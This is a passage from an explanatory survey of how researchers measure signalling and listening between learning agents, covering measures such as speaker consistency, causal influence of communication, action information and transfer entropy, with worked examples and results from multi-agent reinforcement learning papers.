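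A linear message would describe the state as a whole, so its two bits would encode the two most significant digits. Those digits are the most useful to a receiver that knows nothing about the state, but here they would repeat what the second controller already sees, as in the scout's duplicate code, and the third and fourth digits would remain unknown. Martins's scheme for using both channels has this weakness because it rounds the state but sends a linear message, so the two channels carry much the same information.

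With ordinary numbers instead of binary digits, the equivalent strategy is called binning. The first controller rounds the state to a point on a grid coloured in a repeating order, and sends that point's colour. The second controller picks the point of that colour nearest to its observation.

Suppose the grid consists of the even numbers and its points repeat through four colours, so that a two-bit message can identify a colour. Red points are 8 apart, at −2, 6, 14 and so on. If the state is 5.3, the first controller pushes it to 6 and sends "red". Noise of 1.1 then makes the second controller observe 7.1. The nearest grid point is 8, which is wrong, but the nearest red point is 6. The message raises the noise the second controller can tolerate from 1 to 4, and the first controller still never pushes the state by more than 1.

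Grover and Sahai compared binning with Martins's scheme when the message channel also has Gaussian noise. They increased the power available for messages along with the variance of the starting state, so that the message and the observation would convey the state about equally well. As both grew, the ratio of the cost of Martins's scheme to the cost of binning increased without limit.

They also proved that binning, supplemented by simpler strategies in some cases, keeps the objective within 64 times its theoretical minimum when the state is a very long list of numbers. In numerical calculations, the factor was below 8. For a state that is a single number, they found a similar guarantee for each fixed message size, but the guaranteed factor grows without limit as messages get longer.

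### A message that is hard to use without the observation

In the binary example, the message 11 alone helps little in estimating the state. After the first controller has set the last digit to 0, the message leaves four possibilities spread across the whole range (1.5, 3.5, 5.5 and 7.5). The observation alone also leaves four, but they are close together (4, 4.5, 5 and 5.5). Only 5.5 is in both lists, so the message and the observation together identify the state.

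If all the digits are equally likely to be 0 or 1, an estimate of the state made with neither the message nor the observation has an average squared error of about 5.3. The message alone reduces this to 5, and the observation alone reduces it to 0.3. The second controller needs the message to remove that last 0.3, even though the message would seem nearly useless if judged by how well it predicts the state on its own.

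The scout's combined code resembles the binary example in that the partner needs both the message and the step, but the scout's message alone carries 0 bits about the goal. The message in the binary example carries 2 bits about the state, with or without the observation, because it always identifies two of the digits. Grover and Sahai describe such a message as yielding little information by itself, which is true of how closely someone could estimate the state from it, but not of the number of bits it carries.

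The best message also depends on what the second controller can observe. If the noise is strong enough to scramble every digit, the observation conveys nothing, and the message should carry the most significant digits. The first controller then sets as many of the remaining digits to 0 as it can without using too much control effort. Even with the same state and message channel as before, a two-bit message now gives the first two digits instead of the third and fourth.

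## Testing whether agents use their messages

When agents learn their own code instead of using one designed by a control theorist, someone has to work out afterwards what each message is for, usually from a log of what the agents sent. Such a log can be misleading, because messages can closely match what the sender sees or does without affecting the receiver.

Lowe and colleagues therefore distinguish positive signalling from positive listening. An agent shows positive signalling if its messages over an episode depend statistically on its observations or its actions. An agent shows positive listening if another agent could send it some message m for which

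‖π(o, **0**) − π(o, m)‖ > 0.

Here π(o, m) is the receiver's policy when it observes o and receives m, and **0** is a vector of zeros in place of the message. The double bars denote the distance between the expected trajectories in the two cases. Both definitions are deliberately loose, and most agents with a channel will meet them to some degree, so the practical question is how much they signal and listen. Lowe and colleagues reviewed the measures in use and found that most concerned signalling and only one was designed to detect listening.

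### What each measure detects and misses

The simplest test is to train one team with a message channel and one without, then compare their rewards. Silencing a trained team is less reliable, since its networks may fail just because the silence is unfamiliar. If the channel raises the reward, the agents are probably using it, but the information may not be in the symbols themselves. Lazaridou and Baroni mention agents that conveyed information through the number of turns they took before ending a game, regardless of what they sent in those turns. The test can also miss communication. In the scout's game, a team trained without the channel could learn the movement code and score just as well, so the gain would be zero even if the partner in the other team relied entirely on messages.

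Speaker consistency is the mutual information between an agent's message m and its own next action a. The probabilities come from counting how often each message and action occur together over many episodes. *Social Influence as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced a version scaled from 0 to 1. Speaker consistency only detects signalling about the agent's actions. The scout's message identifies the goal perfectly, but its speaker consistency is zero because the scout's step never varies.

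Context independence comes from *Emergence of Communication in an Interactive World with Consistent Speakers* (2018). It measures how closely messages match a list of concepts, such as colours and numbers, that the researcher supplies. For each concept c, let m_c be the message that most strongly indicates it, the one with the highest p(c | m). The score is the average over all concepts of

p(m_c | c) × p(c | m_c),

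which is 1 if every concept has its own message and the agent always uses it. One fairly consistent language in that paper scored 0.74. The measure penalises synonyms. If the scout had four symbols and chose at random between two of them for each goal, its messages would still identify the goal every time, but the score would be only 0.5. A scout that always sent the same symbol would also score 0.5, because p(m_c | c) would be 1 and p(c | m_c) would be 1/2.

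Some researchers report the entropy of the messages sent in a given situation, −Σ p(m | o) log p(m | o). Low entropy means the sender consistently uses the same message in that situation. But an agent that sends the same message in every situation has the lowest possible entropy, so Lowe and colleagues conclude that the measure captures neither signalling nor listening.

Instantaneous coordination was the one existing measure designed for listening. It uses the same formula as speaker consistency but replaces the sender's action with the receiver's next action a′:

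IC = Σ p(a′, m) log [ p(a′, m) / ( p(a′) p(m) ) ].

Researchers can also apply the measure to movements by replacing m with the sender's action. Because it pools all the episodes, it can miss cases where the receiver uses the messages. Suppose a sender always announces its next action truthfully, and the receiver always gives the best reply. If the payoffs change at random from round to round, the best reply to "I'm going left" will be left in some rounds and right in others. Over many rounds, the two replies are equally common after either message, so the score is zero even though the receiver is using the messages.

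A positive instantaneous coordination score is not sufficient evidence of listening, although Lowe and colleagues treat it as such. Under the duplicate code, a partner that watches only the step will still choose the side that the message indicates, so the score will be a full bit.

### Changing the message and watching the receiver

To avoid these problems, Lowe and colleagues proposed the causal influence of communication, which involves an intervention. The one-step version works like this:

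1. Generate a game and give each agent its observation.
2. For every possible message m, find the probability p(m) that the sender would send it, and the probability p(a | m) that the receiver would take each action a after receiving it, with the rest of the game unchanged.
3. Calculate the overall probability of each action, p(a) = Σ p(a | m) p(m).
4. Calculate Σ p(m) p(a | m) log [ p(a | m) / p(a) ] over all messages and actions. This is the mutual information between message and action in this one game.
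5. Repeat for many games and take the average.

Suppose two messages are equally likely, and the receiver goes left 90% of the time after one and 10% of the time after the other. The causal influence is then 0.53 bits. If the payoffs in the next game lead the receiver to react the opposite way to each message, that game also contributes 0.53 bits, whereas pooling the two games would give zero.

If the sender is certain to send one particular message in a given game, p(m) is 1 for that message and 0 for the rest, so the formula gives zero no matter how closely the receiver follows messages. This happens with the scout's message code, because the goal determines the message. Treating all messages as equally likely in step 2 solves the problem.

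The next table gives the measures for the scout and its partner. All values are in bits except context independence. The causal influence values assume that the two messages are equally likely, and the whole table assumes that a partner using the movement code ignores messages.

| Code | Speaker consistency | Context independence | Instantaneous coordination | Causal influence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
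| Message code | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Movement code | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Duplicate code, partner reads the message | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Duplicate code, partner watches the step | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Combined code | 0 | 0.25 | 0 | 1 |

Only causal influence gives the correct result for the partner in every row. It distinguishes the two partners under the duplicate code and detects the combined code, for which context independence is lower than for a channel that carries nothing.

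The one-step version still misses messages that affect behaviour only later or that make sense only as part of a sequence. Checking every possible sequence would take too much computation, so Lowe and colleagues suggest sampling some messages and following the receiver's behaviour for a limited time.

### Agents that announce their moves to nobody

Lowe and colleagues tested these measures on agents playing matrix games. In each round, two agents act at the same time, and each agent's payoff table gives its reward for that pair of actions. Both agents can see both tables. The tables differ, so the agents' interests only partly coincide. Before they act, a randomly chosen agent sends a symbol, and the other sees it and sends one back. The agents had 2, 4 or 8 actions to choose from, with 4, 6 or 10 symbols respectively.

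When the payoffs were the same in every round, the agents did not learn to communicate. In most games, each agent settled on a single action, which the other could adapt to without messages. Speaker consistency was zero even in Battle of the Sexes, where two people want to spend the evening together but prefer different events, and a message could help them coordinate.

The researchers then made the agents less predictable by drawing new payoffs at random for every round. Now the agents seemed to communicate. In the smallest game, speaker consistency was 0.187 nats (a nat is about 1.44 bits), compared with 0.001 for random messages. Context independence was 0.408, compared with 0.137 for random messages, and message entropy was lower. When the researchers plotted the policies of one pair, they saw that one agent was clearly announcing its next action.

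But the other agent was not using the announcements. Lowe and colleagues showed this by training new agents and replacing each symbol they sent with a random one before delivery. The messages these agents sent could not help the receiver, yet they were just as consistent with the senders' actions as the original agents' messages had been. The table gives speaker consistency for this variant and two others, along with the average reward in the smallest game.

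| Training | 2 actions | 4 actions | 8 actions | Reward, 2 actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.202 | 0.510 | 0.541 | 1.43 |
| Messages scrambled before delivery | 0.198 | 0.487 | 0.597 | 1.42 |
| No training of the message output | 0.171 | 0.428 | 0.686 | 1.39 |
| Separate networks for messages and actions | 0.028 | 0.124 | 0.020 | 1.41 |

The rewards are the same to within the margin of error, so the agents lost nothing when their messages became useless.

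Causal influence was also close to its minimum.

| Actions | Symbols | Average causal influence | Minimum | Excess | Games within 2% of the minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 1.408 | 1.386 | 0.022 | 89.3% |
| 4 | 6 | 1.797 | 1.792 | 0.005 | 97.9% |
| 8 | 10 | 2.303 | 2.303 | 0.000 | 99.9% |

The minimum for these averages is the natural logarithm of the number of symbols, not zero, so only the excess over that minimum measures influence. A value of 1.408 therefore does not by itself indicate strong influence. The published formula would give zero for a message with no effect, so the calculation behind the table must have included something extra. Treating all symbols as equally likely and dividing by p(m) once too often would produce exactly these minimums. In the smallest game, the excess was 0.022. It could have been as high as 0.69, the natural logarithm of 2, because there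 are two actions.

### Why useless messages match the actions

The agents' messages matched their actions because of how Lowe and colleagues built the networks. Each agent had one network, with two hidden layers that fed separate outputs for actions and messages. The action output can only divide the values in the last hidden layer with straight boundaries, so training has to put situations that call for different actions on opposite sides of a boundary. The message output divides the same values with straight boundaries too, so it is likely to separate the actions to some extent even if it is untrained.

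Suppose the last hidden layer is a single number, 2 when the agent is about to go left and −2 when it is about to go right. The message output multiplies this number by an arbitrary weight for each of four symbols, say 0.5, −0.3, 0.1 and −0.1, and sends each symbol with probability proportional to the exponential of the result. The agent will then send the first symbol 51% of the time before going left and 9% of the time before going right. Speaker consistency is about 0.15 nats, even though the weights are arbitrary.

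The experiments support this explanation. Plots of the last hidden layer showed inputs grouped by action in the shared network, but not in a separate message network. Leaving the message output untrained barely reduced speaker consistency in the smallest game, while using separate networks nearly removed it. Lowe and colleagues say it disappeared completely, but about a quarter remained in the middle-sized game, perhaps because two separate networks still respond to the same payoffs.

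The agents ignored the announcements even though these were often accurate. To find out why, the researchers trained small networks, called probes, to predict an agent's action from what the other agent had received. Leaving out the message did not significantly reduce the probes' accuracy. Both agents could see both payoff tables, which already gave them most of the information in the message. The message was redundant, like the scout's message under the duplicate code, but it repeated public information instead of a visible step.

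The researchers found the same pattern with a different learning algorithm and with agents that remembered the previous five rounds. They also looked for signs of listening in the weights of the receiver's network. If all the weights on the message inputs are zero, the agent can't be listening. But in these agents, which hardly listened at all, the weights on the messages were about as large as those on the payoffs.

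This is convincing evidence that speaker consistency cannot establish communication on its own. It is not evidence that most learned messages are useless, because neither agent had private information about the payoffs, so they had unusually little to tell each other. Lowe and colleagues do not claim that the problem is frequent, but they expect it could arise wherever messages and actions share layers, which is a common design.

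### Training agents to signal and listen

Agents with useful information to share may still never start using their channel. If the sender's messages are almost random, the receiver does best to ignore them, which leaves the sender no reason to make them informative. Training often makes this worse by rewarding randomness to encourage exploration. In *Biases for Emergent Communication in Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning*, Eccles, Bachrach and colleagues (2019) turned positive signalling and positive listening into training objectives to help agents start communicating.

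For the sender, the natural objective is the mutual information between its message m and its history x, which is H(m) − H(m | x), where H stands for entropy. It is highest when the sender uses all its symbols equally often overall, but always sends the same one after the same history. Maximising this directly gave poor results, probably because the gradients become infinite as the messages become fully predictable. Eccles and colleagues instead minimised

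L_signal = −λ H(m) + ( H(m | x) − H_target )²,

averaged over histories. The first term, with weight λ, encourages variety. The second keeps the randomness that remains after a given history near a target, usually half of the maximum.

For the receiver, they compared its policy with and without the messages:

L_listen = −Σ |π(a | x) − π̄(a | x′)|.

The sum runs over the receiver's actions, and x′ is its history with the messages taken out. The same network computes π̄ with zeros in place of messages, and is trained to predict what the receiver would do on average without knowing the messages. If the receiver goes left 90% of the time with the actual messages and 50% without them, and right otherwise, the loss is −(0.4 + 0.4) = −0.8. Training minimises this loss, so it pushes the receiver to react to messages in some way.

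Neither objective makes the communication useful. A sender can inform its partner about things that don't matter, and most ways of reacting to messages are harmful. The aim is only to get the agents to use the channel, so that the ordinary reward can shape how they use it.

Eccles and colleagues first tried this in a game where the sender and the receiver each see a handwritten digit, and the receiver has to give the sum. The sender can send one of 20 symbols. Without communication, the receiver can only guess the other digit, which works about one time in ten. In the second game, Treasure Hunt, one agent can easily find out which of four tunnels contains treasure but can't reach it, while the other can reach it but has to search. The agents can send one of five symbols at each of the game's 500 steps.

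The researchers ran each version 50 times and counted the runs that clearly did better than was possible, or had ever happened, without communication.

| Added objectives | Adding digits: successful runs | Treasure Hunt: successful runs | Treasure Hunt: average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 28% | 12.45 |
| Signalling | 98% | 84% | 14.22 |
| Listening | 88% | 64% | 13.94 |
| Both | 100% | 94% | 15.14 |

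In the digit game, the researchers also tracked how much each agent could gain by using the channel optimally, given its partner's current behaviour. The sender's potential gain rose first when they trained the receiver to listen, and the receiver's rose first when they trained the sender to signal. This is good evidence that each objective works by giving the other agent an incentive to learn.

A high listening score is weak evidence of communication when agents were trained to achieve it, so the researchers also intervened in Treasure Hunt. They took two successful pairs and, after 100 steps, replaced all further messages with the symbol that most strongly indicated a particular tunnel. In a typical pair, the collector then reached that tunnel in 36 steps on average, compared with 101 when the messages were left alone, so it was clearly acting on the symbol. The code was crude, though.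 The finder went to the rightmost tunnel and spent the rest of the episode reporting whether the treasure was there. Many runs got stuck on similar codes, which help but are far from the best available.

Eccles and colleagues also tried rewarding the sender for influencing the receiver, an idea from *Social Influence as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*. It produced no successful runs in the digit game and no significant improvement in Treasure Hunt. They suggest that this reward doesn't make messages informative because the most influential message need not have anything to do with what the sender sees. The earlier paper had reported faster learning and higher rewards, but in different games, where each agent had its own reward and could choose whom to listen to. In those games, an agent's influence was above its own average less than 10% of the time, so a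 few messages can matter a great deal even when average influence is low.

### Stricter definitions of signalling and listening

A receiver that turns left during silence and right after any message meets the original definition of positive listening, although it can't tell one message from another. Cope and Schoots (2021), in *Learning to Communicate with Strangers via Channel Randomisation Methods*, address this by adding a sensitivity, s, which requires the receiver to respond differently to the message it got than it would have to at least s other messages. The receiver above has a sensitivity of only 1, since its response to a message differs only from its response to silence. They also define a simplified version of positive listening, which compares the receiver's immediate actions instead of the sequences of events that follow.

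Their refinement of signalling identifies which facts a message depends on. A message signals a set of the sender's past observations and actions if knowing that set helps to predict the message even when the rest of the sender's past is known. This is a sensible way to rule out accidental correlations, but it works poorly for duplicated information. If the scout uses the duplicate code and sends its message after stepping towards the goal, the goal and the step each predict the message. Neither helps once the other is known, so the message counts as signalling the two together but neither alone.

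The *message effect*, which Peters and colleagues attribute to Bouchacourt and Baroni, compares the receiver's behaviour after the actual message with its average behaviour after other messages the sender might have sent. It uses a broader definition of a response, which includes the receiver's next message as well as its next action. This is useful in conversations, where the right response to a message may be another message.

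### When influence hurts the sender

In a fully cooperative task, we can reasonably hope that messages will influence the receiver, but when interests conflict, more influence need not mean better communication. Noukhovitch, LaCroix and colleagues (2021) studied this in *Emergent Communication under Competition*, using a game played on a circle. The sender sees its own target and sends a message, and the receiver picks a position on the circle. The receiver's target is b degrees away from the sender's, and each agent loses one point for every degree between its own target and the chosen position. If the receiver guesses at random, each agent loses 90 points on average.

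When messages were single symbols, agents communicated less as b increased, and hardly at all once it reached 120 degrees. When messages were real numbers, the agents seemed to do much better, but at 120 and 150 degrees the receiver was extracting the information at the sender's expense. The receiver hit its own target almost exactly, while the sender usually lost nearly b points, more than if it had sent nothing. Both a measure of influence and the agents' combined score would be high in this case. If b is 120, the losses are 0 and 120 when the receiver hits its own target, and 60 and 60 under a fair compromise, so the total is the same.

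Noukhovitch and colleagues call the lopsided outcome "manipulation" and propose that communication should count only if both agents benefit. They suggest comparing training set-ups by the sum of the squared losses, which is 14,400 for the lopsided outcome and 7,200 for the compromise. They note that even the set-up with the best score may involve manipulation, so researchers still have to check each agent's result. Another set-up with real-valued messages produced communication that benefited both agents, so such messages don't always lead to manipulation.

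Agents can learn not to signal because the reward favours silence. In a negotiation game that Noukhovitch and colleagues reproduced, the agent that moved first took nearly everything when neither side could communicate. The researchers then gave both agents a very easy way to reveal their proposals, by choosing which parts to hide, and the first agent learned to hide everything. Low scores for signalling and listening would look like a failure to learn in this case, but the agent had learned to do what benefited it, much like Mitri's robots that stopped lighting up near food.

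### What papers report now

A survey by Peters and colleagues found that researchers have well-established measures of how agents use messages, but more often measure the language itself by checking whether similar meanings have similar messages. Papers from 2025 and 2026 also use the same terms to mean different things.

*Decentralized Collective World Model for Emergent Communication and Coordination* (2025) compares performance with and without communication, and measures positive signalling by how closely an agent's messages correlate with its observations. *Wireless Communication Enhanced Value Decomposition for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses the gain in reward to measure positive listening. It also redefines speaker consistency as the similarity between messages that agents send about the same type of event. This measure has the same drawback as entropy, because an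 agent that always sends the same message would get a perfect score. The paper's best evidence of listening is an example from a game in which three agents hunt prey on a grid. One agent finds the prey and broadcasts a message, and at the next step a second agent turns round and heads for the prey. The second agent is blind by design, so it can't have been reacting to what it saw.

Researchers also still use causal influence as a training objective. *In-Context Reinforcement Learning via Communicative World Models* (2025) trains one agent to send messages that change another agent's policy. Without this objective, the agents learned more slowly and had lower final scores in some environments.

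Interventions are harder when messages and moves are not separate. *In Pursuit of Predictive Models of Human Preferences Toward AI Teammates* (2025), a study of Hanabi, left out speaker consistency and causal influence because they would have required changes to the game. It kept instantaneous coordination, which needs only a record of play. The researchers expected people to prefer teammates with a middling score on this measure, because an agent whose every move prompts an immediate response may be neglecting plans that take several turns.

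## Measuring the information in behaviour

We can ask of an agent's movements, as of its messages, how much they reveal about what the agent privately knows and how much they affect what another agent does. These two amounts can differ greatly. For example, a robot's turns may reveal its destination but have no effect on partners that never look at it. A robot with nothing to reveal can still make others swerve. We can measure both amounts in bits, but movements are harder to measure than messages because agents in a shared world also react to the same things in it.

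### What an action reveals about a goal

To find out how much an agent reveals, we can compare what it does under different goals. Strouse and colleagues do this with a measure they call action information, which they introduced in a paper on training agents to be open or secretive: Strouse, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2018), in *Learning to Share and Hide Intentions using Information Regularization*. It is the conditional mutual information between the agent's action A and its private goal G, given the visible state S:

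I(A; G | S) = Σ p(g) Σ p(s | g) Σ π_g(a | s) log₂ [ π_g(a | s) / π₀(a | s) ].

The sums run over goals, states and actions. The agent follows policy π_g when its goal is g. Averaging these policies over all the goals gives π₀, which is how the agent seems to behave to someone who doesn't know its goal.

Suppose an agent has one of two equally likely goals. In a square where it goes left for one goal and right for the other, π₀ gives each direction a probability of 1/2, and the action reveals log₂ (1 / 0.5) = 1 bit. In a square where it goes up for either goal, the action reveals nothing. If the agent takes the direction that matches its goal only three times in four, its action reveals 0.19 bits on average, the same amount as the unreliable scout's message.

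Strouse and colleagues added β times the action information to the agent's ordinary reward. This rewards the agent for revealing its goal when β is positive and for hiding it when β is negative. They trained an agent called Alice on a five-by-five grid, with possible goals in the two top corners. Alice was told which corner would earn a point and which would lose one. She trained alone, without a model of any observer.

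With a positive β, Alice moved sideways towards the correct corner from the first step. With a negative β, she went straight up and turned only when she had to. Both routes are equally short, so neither loses reward. When β was zero, Alice's policy was a random mixture of the two.

The researchers then froze Alice's policy and trained a second agent, Bob, who could see Alice's position and actions but did not know the goal. Bob took about 30% longer to reach the goal when Alice had learned to hide it than when she had learned to share it. When β was zero, Bob's results were closer to those with the Alice who had learned to share, so an agent with no incentive to share or hide its goal may still reveal a lot about it.

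Hiding a goal can also require a detour. In a second game, each agent needed a key to open the right door, and Bob had the shorter route. If Alice went straight for the key to her door, Bob could see which door it was and get there first. She could also pick up a master key that opened both doors, but it was further away. With a negative β, Alice learned to fetch the master key about half the time. Bob then beat or tied with her in far fewer than half of episodes, compared with nearly all when she took the direct route.

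Because Alice never trained with Bob, action information measures only what her behaviour makes available. Strouse and colleagues describe it as an upper bound on what an observer can infer, since a real observer may be too simple to extract it all. They also reported results for the best of ten Bobs for each Alice. This reasonably estimates what a capable observer could do, but a typical one might do worse.

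### What a path reveals

Suppose an agent learns which of two rooms it should search, searches the one on the left, and returns to the hall. A partner who arrives now sees it standing in the hall, where it would also be if it had searched the room on the right, so its position conveys 0 bits about which room it searched. A partner who was there all along saw it enter the room on the left, so its path conveys 1 bit. If this partner looks away and misses the search half the time, the path as observed conveys half a bit on average.

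In general, the information in a path is the sum of what each position adds to the ones before it:

I(G; S₁, …, S_T) = Σ I(G; S_t | S₁, …, S_{t−1}).

For the agent that goes from the hall to a room and back, the three terms are 0, 1 and 0.

Strouse and colleagues also trained Alice with a measure based on positions, called state information, I(S; G). It is useful when an observer can't see an agent's actions, such as the torques on a robot's joints. But it is calculated from each position separately, without regard to their order. The agent in the example spends one step in three in a room, so its state information is 1/3 of a bit, even though its path identifies the room with certainty. If the agent searched both rooms and only the order depended on its goal, its state information would be zero, but its path would still convey 1 bit. Zero state information therefore doesn't guarantee that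 a goal is hidden from an observer who remembers earlier positions.

Action information gives a better guarantee, provided the agent chooses each action using only its goal and the current state. An observer who remembers earlier steps can then only find the next action easier to predict, so the path conveys at most the sum of the action information over the episode, and often less. For example, if an agent takes five steps towards its goal and each reveals the same 1 bit, the sum is 5 bits but the path conveys only 1.

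An agent with a memory can get around this limit. Suppose it enters one of two rooms at random, returns to the hall, and then enters the same room again if its goal is on the left or the other room if its goal is on the right. Each choice is equally likely to be left or right whatever the goal, so the action information is zero, even though the two choices together reveal the goal completely. This code works like the scout's combined code, except that a second movement replaces the message. An observer has to remember the first movement to read it.

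### Transfer entropy

To calculate action information, a researcher needs to know what the agent's private goals are. Often there is only a record of what several agents did, with no list of facts they might have been revealing. Transfer entropy, which Schreiber (2000) introduced in *Measuring Information Transfer*, needs only such a record. It measures how much the past of one series, X, improves a prediction of the next value of another, Y, when the predictor already knows Y's own past:

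T(X → Y) = Σ p(y′, y, x) log₂ [ p(y′ | y, x) / p(y′ | y) ].

Here y′ is Y's next value, and y and x are the recent pasts of Y and X. The quantity is the conditional mutual information between X's past and Y's next value, given Y's past.

Schreiber introduced transfer entropy to correct a weakness of time-delayed mutual information, a class of measures that includes instantaneous coordination. Such measures cannot distinguish information that one system passes to another from information the two share because of a common history or input. If two patrol robots follow the same fixed timetable, for example, each robot's position perfectly predicts the other's next position, so the delayed mutual information is high. But each robot's own last position predicts its next one just as well, so the transfer entropy is zero.

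Conditioning on Y's past helps only as far as that past reveals the common input. Schreiber analysed the heart rate and breathing of a sleeping patient and found that more information seemed to pass from heart to breathing than the other way, but he noted that both might still be responding to an external trigger. If researchers know the common input, they can condition on that too.

Even without a common input, transfer entropy can be hard to interpret, as James, Barnett and Crutchfield (2015) show in *Information Flows?* with examples based on the exclusive-or. Applied to agents, they look like this:

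- A robot's next action is the exclusive-or of its own last action and its partner's last action, and the partner acts at random. The transfer entropy from the partner is 1 bit, but the partner's action alone does not help to predict what the robot will do. The information comes from the two actions together, so it is misleading to say that it flowed from the partner.
- A robot's next action is the exclusive-or of the last actions of two partners, which both act at random. The transfer entropy from each partner is zero, although together they determine the robot's action completely. A researcher who tests one pair at a time will conclude that the robot ignores both.

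In the second case, conditioning on one partner's action reveals the missing bit from the other. James and colleagues accept transfer entropy as a measure of how much one series helps predict another, but not as a measure of information flow.

Researchers have also used this measure as a reward. Jiang, Croft and Burke (2024), in *Influence-Based Reward Modulation for Implicit Communication in Human-Robot Interaction*, rewarded or penalised an agent for letting its partner's past movements affect its own next action. Two agents approached each other along a corridor, each with a private goal to meet or pass the other. When their goals matched, pairs with neither the reward nor the penalty succeeded 63.50% of the time, compared with 91.72% when both agents received the reward and 49.70%, no better than chance, when both received the penalty.

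Being responsive was a disadvantage when goals conflicted. A rewarded agent won only 36.62% of those games against an ordinary one. Twenty-six people also played with the trained agents. In cooperative rounds, they did significantly better with the rewarded agent than with the penalised one, but not significantly better than with the ordinary agent. The simulations are good evidence that responsive agents are easier to cooperate with. They don't show how much the agents' movements revealed about their goals. Measuring that would require something like action information.

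### How much another agent uses

A partner may ignore everything that an agent's behaviour reveals. To measure what the partner uses, we have to ask what it would have done if the agent had acted differently. *Social Influence as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, by Natasha Jaques and colleagues, turns this comparison into a reward for the first agent. If the sender takes action a, its counterfactual influence on the receiver's action a′ is

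c = Σ p(a′ | a, v) log₂ [ p(a′ | a, v) / p(a′ | v) ],

where v is what the receiver otherwise sees and remembers, and the sum runs over the receiver's possible actions. The denominator is the receiver's average policy over the actions ã that the sender might have taken:

p(a′ | v) = Σ p(a′ | ã, v) p(ã | v).

Lowe and colleagues' measure, causal influence of communication, applies the same idea to messages. Averaging c over the sender's possible actions gives the conditional mutual information between the two agents' actions, given v.

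Suppose the sender moves one time in ten and otherwise stands still. The receiver goes either north or south, and it goes north with probability 0.8 if the sender moves and 0.2 if the sender stands still. On average the receiver goes north with probability 0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.26. When the sender moves, its influence is 0.8 log₂ (0.8 / 0.26) + 0.2 log₂ (0.2 / 0.74), or about 0.92 bits. When it stands still, its influence is only 0.01 bits, because the receiver does nearly what it would have done on average. The average influence is only about 0.10 bits, because the sender seldom moves.

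The basic version of the measure assumes that the sender acts first in each time step and that the receiver sees this action before choosing its own. Otherwise, each agent's choice could depend on the other's. Jaques and colleagues therefore made some agents influencers, which acted first and received the extra reward. The remaining agents could be influenced but could not influence the influencers. The agents received the influencers' actions as input even when the influencers were out of sight.

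A later version measures the effect on the receiver's action at the next step, so every agent can influence every other. Each agent learns to predict the others' actions and uses those predictions to estimate its influence. It receives the reward only for influencing agents it can see, because its predictions about agents it can't see are less accurate.

### An agent that moves only for apples

Jaques and colleagues tried the basic version in a game called Cleanup, in which five agents collect apples that grow only if someone cleans a river. In one run, the agent with the influence reward learned to move only when it was going to get an apple, while the other agents wandered about as they waited for apples.

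At one moment of high influence, this agent set off towards an apple that a second agent couldn't see. The first agent moved only for apples, so its movement indicated that one was nearby, and the second agent's probabilities for its next action changed. At another moment, the first agent did not head for the apple patch. An agent cleaning the river couldn't see the patch, but could infer from this that no apples had grown. Jaques and colleagues describe this as a binary code for whether there are apples.

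Standing still helped because it made movement informative. If the agent had wandered like the others, a step towards the apples would have conveyed much less, just as random exploration makes Hanabi moves harder to interpret. The habit is also a plausible signal in the biologists' sense, because the extra reward depended on other agents' responses.

The evidence for the code comes from watching selected high-scoring runs. The influence values show that the second agent responded, but Jaques and colleagues did not report how many bits the movements conveyed about apples. Action information would complement counterfactual influence here, because it would measure how reliably the agent moved when there were apples, while counterfactual influence measures how much its movements affected others.

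High influence alone doesn't show that an action informed anyone. In another experiment, one agent was trapped in a box that a second agent could open. When trained with the influence reward, the second agent opened the box in 88% of episodes, compared with none for an ordinary agent, and its influence rose sharply when it did. The trapped agent presumably changed its behaviour mainly because it could now get out, rather than because opening the box conveyed information.

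### Three pursuers and a faster evader

The most detailed attempt to measure implicit communication in bits is *Multi-Agent Curricula and Emergent Implicit Signaling* (Grupen, Lee and Selman, 2022), which trained three pursuers to catch an evader that was sometimes twice as fast as they were, or faster. The pursuers had no message channel, but each could see the position and heading of every agent. The agents moved on a flat surface whose opposite edges were joined, so an agent that left on one side reappeared on the other. Without this, a faster evader could run away for ever.

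The evader followed a fixed rule. It chose the heading θ that minimised

U(θ) = Σ (1 / r_i) cos(θ − θ_i),

where r_i is the distance to pursuer i and θ_i is its direction. The cosine is highest when the evader heads straight for a pursuer, so the rule sends it towards the biggest gap, and nearby pursuers count for more. The pursuers received 50 points for a capture and lost 0.1 for every step without one.

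Each pursuer learned separately, which made the task very hard. Slow pursuers that start with random policies almost never catch the evader, so they get almost no reward to learn from. Grupen and colleagues therefore started the pursuers at 1.2 times the evader's speed and lowered this ratio in stages to 0.4. Early in training, the pursuers also gained experience by running straight at the evader. In tests of the early stages of training, only teams with both kinds of help learned to coordinate.

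The researchers compared the trained team with three others, over 100 test chases for each of five random seeds.

| Team | Do pursuers respond to teammates' positions? | Where they were at the moment of capture | Success as they became slower |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy: each runs straight at the evader | No | At any angle | Dropped off once they were no faster than the evader |
| Trained without seeing teammates | No | Each always at the same angle | Failed at 0.8 of the evader's speed |
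| Pincer: a hand-written rule for surrounding the evader | Yes | At any angle | Failed at 0.8 |
| Trained while seeing teammates | Yes | Each at a preferred angle, with adjustments | Still succeeded at 0.5 |

The team that trained without seeing each other learned a convention in which each pursuer always approached from its own side. This worked until the evader became too fast. Pursuers clearly benefited a great deal from being able to see their teammates. The comparison between this team and the full one is the strongest evidence in the study, because the two teams had the same training and differed only in whether pursuers could observe each other.

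Grupen and colleagues measured how much information passed between pursuers by calculating the instantaneous coordination between one pursuer's action and another's at the next step. For the full team, this rose as the pursuers became slower, reaching an average of 0.375 bits per step, while no other team exceeded 0.15. The measure was above its average for the chase at 10–15% of steps for most teams, but at nearly 30% for the full team at low speeds. In recorded chases, the full team's pursuers sometimes backed away from the evader to keep their formation.

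These pursuers have no private goals, since each can see everything the others see. The information in question is where a teammate is and where it is going. One of the other results shows why 0.375 bits should not be read as the amount a pursuer got from each teammate at each step.

### Phantom coordination

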